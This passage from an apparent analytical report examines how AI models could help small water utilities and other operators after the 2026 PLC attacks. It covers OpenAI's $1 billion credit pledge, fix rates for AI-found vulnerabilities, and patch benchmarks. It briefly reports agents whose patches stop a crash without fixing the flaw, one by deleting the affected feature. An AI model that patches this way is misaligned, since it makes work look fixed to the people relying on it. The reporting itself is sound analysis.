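Changing a default password requires even less help from AI. Christopher Hills of the security company BeyondTrust told SecureWorld that the job takes discipline and follow-through more than investment. Someone has to connect to each controller, set a new password, store it safely and share it with the people who need it. A model can write the steps for a particular PLC, but the manufacturer's manual usually has them.

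An operator has to turn the key switch by hand at the station and should check the PLC's program first, because the "run" position locks in whatever program is there, including one an attacker has altered.

AI could be more useful for reviewing logs. The agencies advise utilities to record connections to their modems and review the records regularly, but a two-person utility is likely to skip such tedious work. A model could check the records every night and flag any connection from a foreign hosting company. In the days before the attacks, such a warning might have revealed someone testing whether they could get in. Once an attacker had started changing settings, a warning would have helped only if someone was awake and could reach the station quickly.

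DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding Vanderbilt University and the partners in Jake Braun's volunteer project to train AI agents that defend water systems' OT in real time. These agents might cut off an intruder before an operator could, but they would need some control over live equipment, which goes against OpenAI's advice to its customers.

### Checking a controller for tampering

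Code analysis could help the most here. Engineers usually program PLCs in ladder logic, a kind of diagram in which each rung is a rule, such as "if the tank is below 10 feet, start the pump". A project file holds these rules and the PLC's settings.

In the earlier attacks that the agencies attributed to Iran-affiliated hackers, the intruders copied project files, altered them and loaded them back. At one American victim, they left the working rules in place but added others that overrode the safety limits. Some changes disabled shutdowns and alarms, so equipment could enter a dangerous state without warning the operators. The intruders also altered reusable blocks of code, which an engineer might trust without opening.

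The agencies recommend using the manufacturer's checking tools and comparing the running program with a good copy. If a utility has a good copy, ordinary comparison software can find any difference, and AI can help operators understand what the difference does. For example, the comparison might show an extra rung that resets the high-water alarm many times a second. An operator may not see what the rung is for, but could use a model to learn that it keeps the alarm from ever sounding.

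A utility without a good copy of its program would benefit more. A model could read the whole program and list anything suspicious, such as an alarm that can't go off or a pump with no upper limit. The operator would still have to say which of these were deliberate, because an old program may contain strange rules that someone added for a good reason.

Before a model can analyze a PLC's program, somebody has to copy the program off the PLC and put it into a form the model can read, usually with the manufacturer's software. That may be impossible while the attacker's password is in place. The analysis would have mattered to only some of July's victims. The attackers commonly changed addresses and passwords, while the FBI mentioned "at least one organization" where programs were altered.

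### Getting the water running again

Manual operation limited the damage in Braham and New Jersey. It requires people who know how to run the equipment without its controller and can get to it in time. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practice running equipment manually.

CISA directed utilities with a locked MicroLogix 1400 to Rockwell's instructions for regaining control of a PLC whose password is unknown. It also told utilities to keep a clean backup of the PLC's contents in case of a lockout. A model could guide an operator through those instructions if the contractor can't be reached at night. It could also check the backup for malicious rules before the operator loads it. If there is no backup, a model could draft a new program from the operator's description of the station, but someone would have to test it on the real pump.

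Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) also distinguished between large and small utilities in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, calling for stronger defenses at large ones, hands-on help for smaller ones and federal support for both. For many small utilities, the most useful help in July would probably have been a technician driving to a list of pump stations with a few spare gateways. A good AI model on a laptop could have helped that technician cover more stations.

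AI review would help more against attacks on suppliers. In late August, SC Media reported that attackers had leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control systems to water utilities. Barracuda, a ransomware group that says it works for profit, claimed responsibility, so the theft was probably unrelated to July's attacks. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs warned that attackers could use the stolen documents and an AI model without safeguards to build tools for attacking Micro-Comm's products. A supplier can use the same kind of model to find and patch flaws in its own code first.

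### OpenAI's offer to the affected states

Within two weeks of the attacks, OpenAI offered Michigan $1 million in credits, plus technical assistance, according to a 7 August Detroit Free Press report summarized by SamSearch, a company that sells software to government contractors. Laura Wotruba, a spokesperson for Michigan's technology department, confirmed that the state had received the offer.

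When OpenAI described the offer in September, it didn't make clear whether the affected states and utilities had to share the $1 million. If each of the 12 known states could have received as much as Michigan, the offer would have totaled up to $12 million. The $1 billion pledge would then be about 80 times the earlier offer instead of a thousand times.

In its only sentence about the results, OpenAI said that teams reviewed code and configurations and then developed and checked patches. A model could plausibly have helped with these tasks after the attacks. But OpenAI didn't name any state or utility, or say how many flaws the teams fixed, who did the work, or whether the teams found or disconnected any exposed controllers. The patches were probably changes to scripts, settings or the utilities' own software, because only Rockwell can patch the built-in software of a MicroLogix.

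Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed these results. Michigan confirmed only the offer, although SamSearch's headline describes OpenAI as providing the support. Help Net Security's report on the pledge mentioned the help, but as background from OpenAI's announcement. A week after the pledge, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense for federal, state, local, and tribal governments* (2026) listed achievements by government users, but none from a water system. One was that Georgia's revenue department had cut the time to digitize a tax form from up to two weeks to 15 minutes.

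Utilities have good reasons to keep quiet about their defenses, so the lack of confirmation doesn't mean the help failed. A state could still publish the number of exposed controllers before and after OpenAI's help without naming any towns.

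## Whether flaws found by AI get fixed

Most of the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in open-source software in 2026 had no known fix as of the latest public counts. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported through Anthropic's program and 23% of those reported through Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits. Companies that used AI on their own code seem to have done better, though they published fewer numbers. None of these counts covers whether the fixes were installed on the machines that need them, which is the step that matters most to a water utility.

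### From a suspected flaw to a protected system

A repair goes through seven stages:

1. **Find.** A person or a model notices something that looks unsafe.
2. **Validate.** Someone shows that an attacker could really use it and judges how serious it is.
3. **Report.** The finder tells the people responsible for the software, usually in private.
4. **Write a patch.** A programmer or a model changes the code.
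5. **Test.** Someone checks that the change blocks the attack and that the software still does its job.
6. **Release.** The developers publish a version that contains the patch.
7. **Install.** Each user puts that version on each affected machine.

OpenAI's Defense Factory follows a similar sequence inside one company. For most software, people who don't know each other handle different steps, and the slowest of them limits how quickly the work gets done.

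Suppose a small software team can validate 10 findings a week and can write, test and release 5 patches. Without AI, it finds 4 real flaws a week and fixes all of them. Then it starts using a model that finds 40 a week, all real. The team now validates 10 of these and fixes 5, leaving 30 findings unchecked and 5 confirmed flaws unpatched each week. After 26 weeks, it has fixed 130 flaws, compared with 104 without AI, but it also has 780 unchecked findings and 130 confirmed flaws waiting for a patch.

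Finding flaws ten times faster has therefore raised the number of repairs by a quarter. If the team could also write patches twice as fast, it would fix 10 a week.

The longer list still has some value, because the team can patch the worst flaws first. But someone could steal the list, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws without it.

One update can contain many fixes, so a utility that can stop a machine only every three months installs all the waiting fixes at once. By then, the machine may have run with some of those flaws for three months after the patch came out.

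### The 10,000 serious flaws

On 22 May, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted cyber-defense program, had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly a month. Most partners had found hundreds each in their own software. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws it reported, or 97 flaws when all severities are counted. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* mistakenly reported that only 97 of the 10,000 had patches, which would be about 1%.

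The partners' few published results are more encouraging. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and a Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual. These companies could change their own code without waiting for others. In early results from Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for businesses, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic gave the same explanation.

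Some of the 10,000 flaws may be less serious than they first looked. In the open-source scan, reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical. Anthropic did not say who had rated the partners' flaws.

### Two open-source programs, stage by stage

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source scan. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so readers can see what has changed since then. OpenAI and Trail of Bits have each published an undated tally for Patch the Planet.

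| Stage | Anthropic's scan, 22 May | Anthropic's scan, 2 November | Patch the Planet, earlier tally | Patch the Planet, later tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | Not given | Not given |
| Reported flaws or issues | 1,596 | 5,087 | 858 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | Not given | Not given | 263 | 679 |
| Fixes the project accepted | 97 | 629 | 143 | 472 |
| Share with an accepted fix | 6% | 12% | 17% | 23% |
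| Without an accepted fix | 1,499 | 4,458 | 715 | 1,583 |
| Installed by users | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

In both programs, the share of flaws with a fix rose, but the number without a fix also rose. Between May and November, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week, while its total of patches grew by about 23 a week.

Part of the gap exists because some flaws were reported recently, and maintainers normally get 90 days before the finder publishes details. But even if all 629 patches had been for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

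Some of the reported flaws didn't need a fix. Almost two-thirds of the reports in the November total went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also found many duplicates among its reports and removed them from the November totals. It may also undercount fixes, because maintainers sometimes make them without announcing them.

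Reports also back up before they reach maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Anthropic attributes the delay to limited capacity. Some maintainers had also asked it to send reports more slowly.

These are Anthropic's own counts. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noticed that the dashboard listed the same 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks after its launch, although Anthropic had claimed 88 advisories. The public lists are now much longer. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before releasing the details, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered them.

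### What OpenAI's programs fixed

Patch the Planet is the closest thing to a test of AI combined with expert help. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each project and filters the models' findings, which include many false positives.

The first week covered 19 projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and 51 public issues. Maintainers had already accepted 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. Some of the pull requests added tests, security scanning or features that maintainers had wanted, so the total isn't a count of flaws. The public count also leaves out flaws the engineers reported privately. In one such case, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, fixed eight problems within hours.

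AI also sped up the search for flaws that week. In under a day, GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing lab, a system that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Trail of Bits estimated that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

Patching has not kept up with discovery. In the latest tally from Trail of Bits, 1,376 of the 2,055 issues (two-thirds) were still waiting for someone to write a patch. Maintainers had accepted 472 of the 679 patches written, and the other 207 were still open. One maintainer said the patches "only needed minor tweaks", though Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish.

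OpenAI's largest counts of flaws found and fixed come from Codex Security, its code-scanning tool. In 30 days of early testing, it reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. By June, the cloud version had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. OpenAI said people had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed and the system had automatically classified over 500,000 as fixed.

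The fix rate can't be calculated from either figure, because OpenAI did not publish the total number of findings. It also didn't say how the automatic check works or how many of the findings were serious. OpenAI's later developer post *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* still cited the June scanning totals. OpenAI seems to have published no count of flaws found, confirmed and fixed across all Daybreak customers.

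GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox during OpenAI's safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. Nobody broke into Firefox at the contest, and OpenAI says five of the six registered Firefox entries were withdrawn because of the patch.

### The load on maintainers

Early complaints about AI-written bug reports were mostly about false ones. The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer tool with billions of installations, ended their reward program for bug finders in early 2026, after the share of reports that described a real vulnerability dropped below 5%. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share was back to about 16% by April.

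Good reports also take work to handle. In October, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described the problem as high-quality reports arriving in large volumes. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he said that each report takes hours to days to assess and that better reports take longer. Several people often run the same tools and report the same flaw. The reports rarely include a fix, but once he has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. Validation is therefore the slow stage at curl, while in Patch the Planet, where paid engineers validate the reports, the slow stage is writing patches.

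Looking beyond curl, Liu and colleagues used AI models, with human checks, to classify 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects had received from the start of 2024 to the end of September 2026. The share involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the share judged valid rose by about five percentage points a quarter.

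Maintainers had reached no clear verdict on 62% of the reports of bugs discovered by AI. They also rejected 24% of AI-generated reproducers (steps or code meant to demonstrate a bug), compared with 5% of other reproducers. The total number of bug reports stayed fairly stable, so not every project in the sample was facing a surge. But many security reports are sent privately, and the researchers could not count those.

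Liu and colleagues also sent maintainers 53 reports of their own on bugs that AI had found, after checking and reproducing each one. Maintainers accepted 70% of the reports. Careful checking by the sender seems to save maintainers work, but the sender needs the skill to do it.

### Whether AI writes good patches

AI models add to the queue of unfixed flaws by finding new ones, but they would also help shorten it if they could write reliable patches. Recent tests suggest that their patches often stop a particular attack but less often repair the underlying flaw.

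*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 flaws from real C and C++ projects, each with an input that crashed the program. A task counted as fully solved only if the patched program also survived related attacks, gave the right output for ordinary inputs and passed the project's own tests. The best agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available through Daybreak Blue. It stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks but fully solved only 59.2%. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task added about two points.

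The failures show why patches need to be tested against more than one attack. Agents often added a check where the program crashed, although the mistake that caused the crash was elsewhere. In nDPI, a library that analyzes network traffic, one agent prevented a crash by deleting the feature that contained the flaw. A similar patch to a utility's monitoring script could block an attack but also disable the tank readings.

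The researchers deliberately chose flaws whose cause was somewhere other than where the program crashed, so agents would probably do better on a typical set of flaws. But their manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check fixed only part of the flaw.

AI models did worse on complex flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 6,080 patches that one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model wrote for six recent flaws. Of these, 26% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20% fixed it but changed something unrelated, and 54% left the flaw open, added a new one or both. The share of clean fixes was 31% when the models were given correct advice about the flaw and its repair, and 15% when the advice was wrong. An attempt cost two or three dollars, not counting the work of confirming that the patch was right.

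Six difficult flaws can't represent all software, and 1Password later acknowledged criticism that its settings may have limited the models' performance. 1Password's finding about advice is still relevant to small operators, who may not know enough to notice that they have given a model the wrong explanation.

An earlier test, reported in *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026), used a smaller Google model, which got one prompt per attempt and no chance to try out its patch. Of 319 patches for Java programs, 24.8% were fully correct, and another 10.3% passed all the ordinary tests but left the program open to attack. Al-Maamari notes that SAN2PATCH, a 2025 system, had reached 79.5% on a different set of flaws by dividing the repair into steps. Researchers judged success differently in each of these tests, so the percentages don't show a trend.

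None of the three 2026 studies tested GPT-6 Astra or its successors, which may write better patches.

### Release and installation

An accepted patch can still take a long time to reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in the main copy of their code but not in a released version. These missing fixes used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find. That helps defenders, but an attacker can work out the flaw from the public fix and attack people who still have the unfixed version. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar warning from Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit.

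Some suppliers have responded by releasing updates more often. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week cycle because AI was finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). More frequent updates protect only the customers who install them promptly.

Even rich organizations are struggling to fix so many flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Not all of them were found by AI. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in one monthly update in July. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found, which a community bank could not afford to do.

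Rushing patches also carries risks. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and others, and press reports suggested that rushed patches had partly caused them. More hopefully, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, thought that month that the surge in AI-prompted patches might have peaked.

### What a utility or bank can fix itself

Most of these results are about people who can change the code. A small operator can change only part of what it depends on, as these typical examples show.

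| Kind of weakness | At a water utility | At a community bank | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and access | A modem open to the internet, a default password | A former employee's account that still works | The operator |
| Its own code | A script that copies tank levels | A script that moves customer files | The operator or its contractor |
| Standard software on site | Windows, firewall software | Windows, firewall software | The vendor writes the patch and the operator installs it |
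| Specialized equipment | The built-in software of a PLC | The software in a cash machine | The manufacturer writes the patch, if it still supports the product, and someone installs it on site |
| Hosted services | Online billing | Account-keeping software that a vendor runs | The vendor does both |

No public survey seems to measure how much of a utility's or bank's exposure vendors must fix and how much the operator can fix itself. If exposure means flaws in code, vendors must fix nearly all of it, because small operators write so little software. Operators can fix much more of it if exposure means the routes attackers have used. In July, attackers got into water systems mainly through exposed controllers and default passwords, which utilities could correct without a patch.

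A community bank probably depends on vendors to fix a larger share of its serious flaws than a water utility does, because a vendor often runs the bank's most important system. That can be an advantage, because when the vendor fixes a hosted system, every bank that uses it gets the repair without doing anything. By contrast, a patch for a programmable logic controller (PLC) at a pump station has no effect until someone goes there to install it.

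Equipment makers also build other people's code into their products, which further delays fixes. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificates computers use to prove their identity. The library's developers have patched it, but each manufacturer that uses it must put the new version into its products, and then the owners must install the update. Anthropic's list also includes a high-severity flaw in open62541, a library that manufacturers use to let industrial machines communicate. A utility may not know that its equipment contains either library.

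### Using the tools with few technical staff

The programs with good results had people who could judge a finding and the authority to change the code. Many of the organizations on OpenAI's priority list have neither. A water utility that uses its credits to search for unknown flaws in a controller may end up with a list of possible flaws that it can't confirm and only the manufacturer can act on. It would do better to start with the basic safeguards, then ask the model which available patches are most urgent to install.

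The MS-ISAC pilot is designed for some of the slower stages, and SecurityBrief Asia reports that it should also produce a process others can copy. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical without guidance, and that a project's own security documents greatly reduced false alarms. The pilot could prepare similar documents for a typical small water system, such as a description of which equipment keeps the water flowing and which only records the flow.

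A shared body could also prevent duplicate reports. If 300 utilities own the same controller and each asks a model to examine it, the manufacturer could receive 300 reports of the same flaw, much as Stenberg receives duplicates at curl. MS-ISAC or WaterISAC could confirm the flaw once, send a single report and tell all 300 utilities how to protect the controller until the manufacturer fixes it.

When a flaw is in the equipment itself, some of the help might do more good at the manufacturers and the open-source projects they rely on. An engineer who spent a week with one of them, as in Patch the Planet, could fix a flaw for thousands of utilities at once. Each utility would still have to find a day when it could stop the pump and install the update.

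## What $1 billion in credits buys, and how much has been used

By early December 2026, halfway through the six-month program, OpenAI seems not to have published how many credits defenders had used. It also hasn't explained how it calculated the $1 billion figure. Depending on the method, the program could cost OpenAI about $300 million to $1.4 billion if defenders used all the credits, though many small utilities couldn't use all of theirs.

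### List price, discounted price or cost

OpenAI could be valuing the credits at its list price, at the lower price many recipients would otherwise pay, or at what it spends to run the models. It publishes rates for Daybreak, although The Next Web complained that there was no list price to measure the pledge against. In late October, OpenAI charged business customers $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Blue with GPT-5.6 Sol, and $12.50 and $75 for Red. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used such rates to value the pledge.

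Many customers pay less than these rates. Large customers can negotiate discounts, and verified government bodies get Blue at half price from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 under the agreement in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). During that period, a dollar of Blue credit counted at list price therefore saves a verified city only 50 cents.

"Subsidized" is also ambiguous, because a subsidy can cover all or part of a bill. Ukraine's access is free, and so were the credits OpenAI offered after the summer's water attacks. OpenAI has promised other recipients only "subsidized access". If they had to pay half, OpenAI would cover $500 million of every $1 billion in access.

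To see how far these values can differ, suppose GPT-5.6 Sol reads 20 million tokens and writes 2 million while reviewing a utility's firewall settings and scripts. At the Blue rates, the review would cost 20 × $4 + 2 × $20 = $120. A town with the government discount would pay $60. The $120 figure is plausible, since Britain's AI Security Institute paid about $85 when it used closed models to run one full attack on a simulated network. The real bill could be lower because OpenAI charges a tenth as much for input it has recently processed and stored.

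OpenAI's own cost depends on its margin, the share of the price left after it has paid for the computing. Outsiders' estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

- The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* gives a "compute margin" of about 70% in October 2025, up from 35% in January 2024. The figures come from internal data obtained by The Information. As Fortune (2025) explains, this measure subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users.
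- PitchBook (2026) puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, but that includes about $2.9 billion spent on serving people who pay nothing. Sacra also gives 33%.
- Epoch AI set $6 billion of revenue against $4 billion for running the models, a margin of around 30%.

None of these margins is specific to Daybreak. The 70% figure is the closest match, because free ChatGPT users don't add to the cost of a utility's review, but it is more than a year old and OpenAI has since changed its models and prices. At an assumed margin of 30% to 70%, the $120 review would cost OpenAI $36 to $84. The table applies the same assumption to the whole pledge.

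| If OpenAI counts the $1 billion at | Use at list price | Cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $1 billion | $300–700 million |
| Half price, as for government bodies | $2 billion | $600 million–$1.4 billion |
| Its own cost | $1.4–3.3 billion | $1 billion |

The first row is the most natural reading because credits are normally deducted at the listed rates. On that reading, the program would cost 2–5% of the $14.1 billion Sacra expects OpenAI to spend running its models in 2026.

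Even this range assumes an average cost. OpenAI reserves much of its computing in advance, and PitchBook puts the company's commitments for 2026 at $15 billion. If some of those servers would otherwise be idle, using them to review a water utility's files adds little to OpenAI's costs. If they are all busy, OpenAI has to turn away paid work, and the lost revenue could be close to the list price.

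For comparison, $300–700 million in cash would pay 3,000 to 7,000 security engineers $100,000 each for a year. OpenAI can't simply turn reserved computing into salaries, and it might not find that many engineers. But a utility given the choice would probably prefer part of an engineer's time to tokens of the same value.

These prices have little to do with the value to the user. The $120 review is worth far more than $120 if it leads a utility to close a port that an attacker would have used, but OpenAI can count the $120 toward its target even if nobody reads the results.

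### How the choice of model changes the total

OpenAI's most expensive cyber model costs 200 times as much per token as the cheapest model available through Blue. The table's prices for the invented review are based on the rate card and two OpenAI developer pages, *Flagship models* and *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of the review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $3 |
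| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue | $4 / $20 | $120 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $240 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $300 |
| Daybreak Red | $12.50 / $75 | $400 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 / $100 | $600 |

The table shows that dollars used are a poor measure of work done. A defender who switches on Codex's fast mode, for example, pays twice the normal rate for the same tokens. The table doesn't show which model is the best value, because a stronger model may finish in fewer tokens or find flaws that a cheaper one misses.

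Prices have also changed since the pledge. GPT-6 Astra, released the same day, cost $10 and $50. Its successor in November cost 20% less, so the same credits now buy more use of OpenAI's best general model than they did in September. GPT-5.6 Sol may have become more expensive, because OpenAI planned to end its promotional rate on 30 November.

### Dividing it among the defenders

The next table divides the $1 billion equally among several groups and shows how many $120 reviews each share would buy.

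| Group | Approximate number | Share of $1 billion | Reviews each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations already on Daybreak in September | 2,000 | $500,000 | 4,200 |
| Community banks | 4,000 | $250,000 | 2,100 |
| Water systems that supply towns | 50,000 | $20,000 | 170 |
| Local governments | 90,000 | $11,100 | 90 |
| All public water systems | 150,000 | $6,700 | 55 |

OpenAI has no plan to divide the money this way, and the groups overlap. But even the smallest share is more than many recipients could use. A single $120 review gave the hypothetical IT employee, who has four hours a week for security, 80 weeks of work. The rest of her $6,700 would pay for another 54 reviews, which would mostly add to her backlog.

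The same limit applies to the program as a whole. At $120 each, $1 billion buys about 8.3 million reviews. If a person needed only two hours to read and check the results of each one, that would take 16.7 million hours, or the full-time work of about 16,000 people for six months, not including the time needed to fix anything.

The target is also ambitious compared with OpenAI's sales. To meet it, the program's recipients would have to use about $500 million in credits a quarter at list prices. According to Sacra, OpenAI took in $6.7 billion from all its customers in the second quarter of 2026, so the recipients' usage would equal about 7% of its sales.

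Larger organizations could use credits much faster. A regional grid operator or a big city can have agents scan its code and settings around the clock, and an open-source project can check every proposed change. Red users would also use up their credits sooner because their models cost more. If 500 organizations used $1 million each, they would use half the total.

OpenAI is already talking to some of the largest candidates for the credits. On 9 September, six days after the pledge, Sam Altman spoke to electric utility executives about using Daybreak at their trade association's annual meeting (Mak 2026, *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*). Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Company and NextEra Energy attended. Mak doesn't report that OpenAI offered them subsidized credits, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't limit recipients' size.

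The six-month target works against the program's purpose, because the easiest way to use $1 billion in credits by March is to give them to organizations that already have security teams.

### When the credits end

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its application form gives an expiry date for credits, so it isn't clear whether a town that gets them in February would have to use them by early March. A deadline that soon would favor quick scans over slow repairs. A later deadline would let the town check in the summer that its repairs still worked.

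After the credits run out, government bodies can keep using Blue at half price until the end of 2028. A town that runs a monthly review that normally costs $120 would pay $720 a year. A town-owned utility presumably qualifies too, but a rural power cooperative, a private water company or a community bank does not, and would pay $1,440. Red has no government discount.

Continuous work costs more. Suppose a model reads 5 million tokens of security logs every night and writes a 100,000-token report. GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $22 a night, or about $8,000 a year at full price and $4,000 with the discount. GPT-6 Luna would cost about $200 a year at full price, but it might miss more, so a utility would benefit from comparing the two models' reports while its credits cover both.

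These sums are small compared with a salary. The price of tokens was probably never the main obstacle for many small public bodies, which supports the critics who say staffing should come first. Larger private utilities can face a different problem. Mak notes that rules on which costs utilities can recover from customers may limit what they spend on technology. A power company that found Daybreak useful during the subsidy might still need its regulator's approval to include the expense in its rates.

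### Whether Ukraine has a second billion

The $1 billion or more in tokens that Johnson reported with the Ukrainian agreement is very likely the original pledge rather than an additional one. OpenAI had called that pledge a "global commitment" and said it intended to expand the program to partner countries in the coming weeks. The agreement came 20 days later. OpenAI would have had good reason to announce a doubling of its largest defensive commitment, but it led its own statement on the agreement with an offer of access, without mentioning a sum. In early October, the banner on the Daybreak page still advertised $1 billion in credits.

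Ukraine's share would then come out of the same total as Minnesota's or Michigan's, but it could be small. Ukraine's response team handles roughly 6,000 incidents a year. If each needed a $120 review, the reviews would cost $720,000, less than 0.1% of the pledge. Scanning the code of whole ministries would cost more, but Ukraine would have to do a great deal of it to crowd out American utilities.

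### Reported use since September

OpenAI does not seem to have published how many organizations have joined the program, how many credits it has granted, or how many of those credits they have used. The only public enrollment figure is the 2,000 organizations and workspaces that had Daybreak before the program began. Results from the MS-ISAC pilot do not seem to be public either.

At an even pace, defenders would have used about $500 million in credits by 3 December. A slower start would be normal, because a utility has to apply, pass an identity check and train someone before it uses many tokens. The lack of a published total therefore doesn't show that the program is failing. But OpenAI chose a six-month target itself, and it can see every customer's use in its billing records, so it could publish a total without naming any utility.

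OpenAI has kept adding to Daybreak. On 5 November, it released the model described in its paper *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI trained the model to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. The release expands what approved organizations can do, but it doesn't show how many small operators have been able to use the service.

If OpenAI publishes a figure, readers will need to check whether it counts credits granted or credits used. If OpenAI gave 10,000 utilities $100,000 each in credits, it could announce that it had distributed the whole $1 billion. If each utility then used $2,000, total use would be $20 million, which would cost OpenAI between $6 million and $14 million on the assumed margins.

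### Other help for the same operators

Small operators can also turn to government, volunteers and other companies for help. The table compares the main programs. Their sizes aren't directly comparable because credits, unlike cash, can only buy tokens.

| Program | Form of help | Size | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Credits, training and support | $1 billion over six months | No enrollment figure |
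| Project Watershed 250 | Free tools and services from 13 companies | No published value | Water utilities in Texas |
| Water Watch Center | Cyber help for water systems | No published value | Contact with over 100 systems by November |
| Federal grants to state and local governments | Cash | $1 billion over four years, from 2021 | Nationwide |
| Federal program for rural and town-owned power utilities | Grants and technical help | $250 million over five years, from 2021 | More than 500 utilities by January 2026 |
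| Jake Braun's volunteer project | Experts' time | Depends on volunteers | Rural water utilities |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Credits, and cash for open-source groups | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in cash | Mainly makers of widely used software |

Project Watershed 250 is the closest public counterpart to OpenAI's program. The White House and Texas launched it on 31 August, three days before OpenAI's pledge, and it also runs for six months. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists the 13 companies involved, which include Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Dragos, but not OpenAI. The Texas Cyber Command oversees the work, with EPA and CISA as federal partners.

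*White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the companies will look for vulnerabilities and strengthen defenses, and that the pilot will stress-test utilities. The mix of suppliers could be an advantage. Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks make firewalls, and Dragos specializes in industrial systems, so they cover more of what went wrong in July than an AI model can. The pilot's weakness is that it covers one state. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said only that its lessons would inform a possible expansion to others.

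The Water Watch Center, which opened in August after the attacks on water systems, has at least published a count. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 systems had contacted the center by late November. Not all of them may have signed up, as the headline implies, since a utility may ask a question and go no further. Even 100 systems is only about one in 500 of those that supply towns. Uptake was this slow among operators who had just seen their neighbors attacked, which suggests that OpenAI could also struggle to get utilities to use its program.

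Braun's volunteers can do things that credits can't, such as visit a pump station and find an unrecorded modem. But a project like his can grow only as fast as it recruits experts, while OpenAI can serve another thousand customers in a day if it has the servers.

Anthropic's credits go mostly to software makers, so a small utility benefits only indirectly. They also buy less per dollar than OpenAI's. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Mythos Preview, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, the hypothetical review would cost $750, and $100 million would pay for about 133,000 reviews.

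The $1 billion in federal grants that Congress provided in 2021 would come to about $2,800 a year each if divided among 90,000 local governments. Unlike credits, that money can be spent on wages or equipment.
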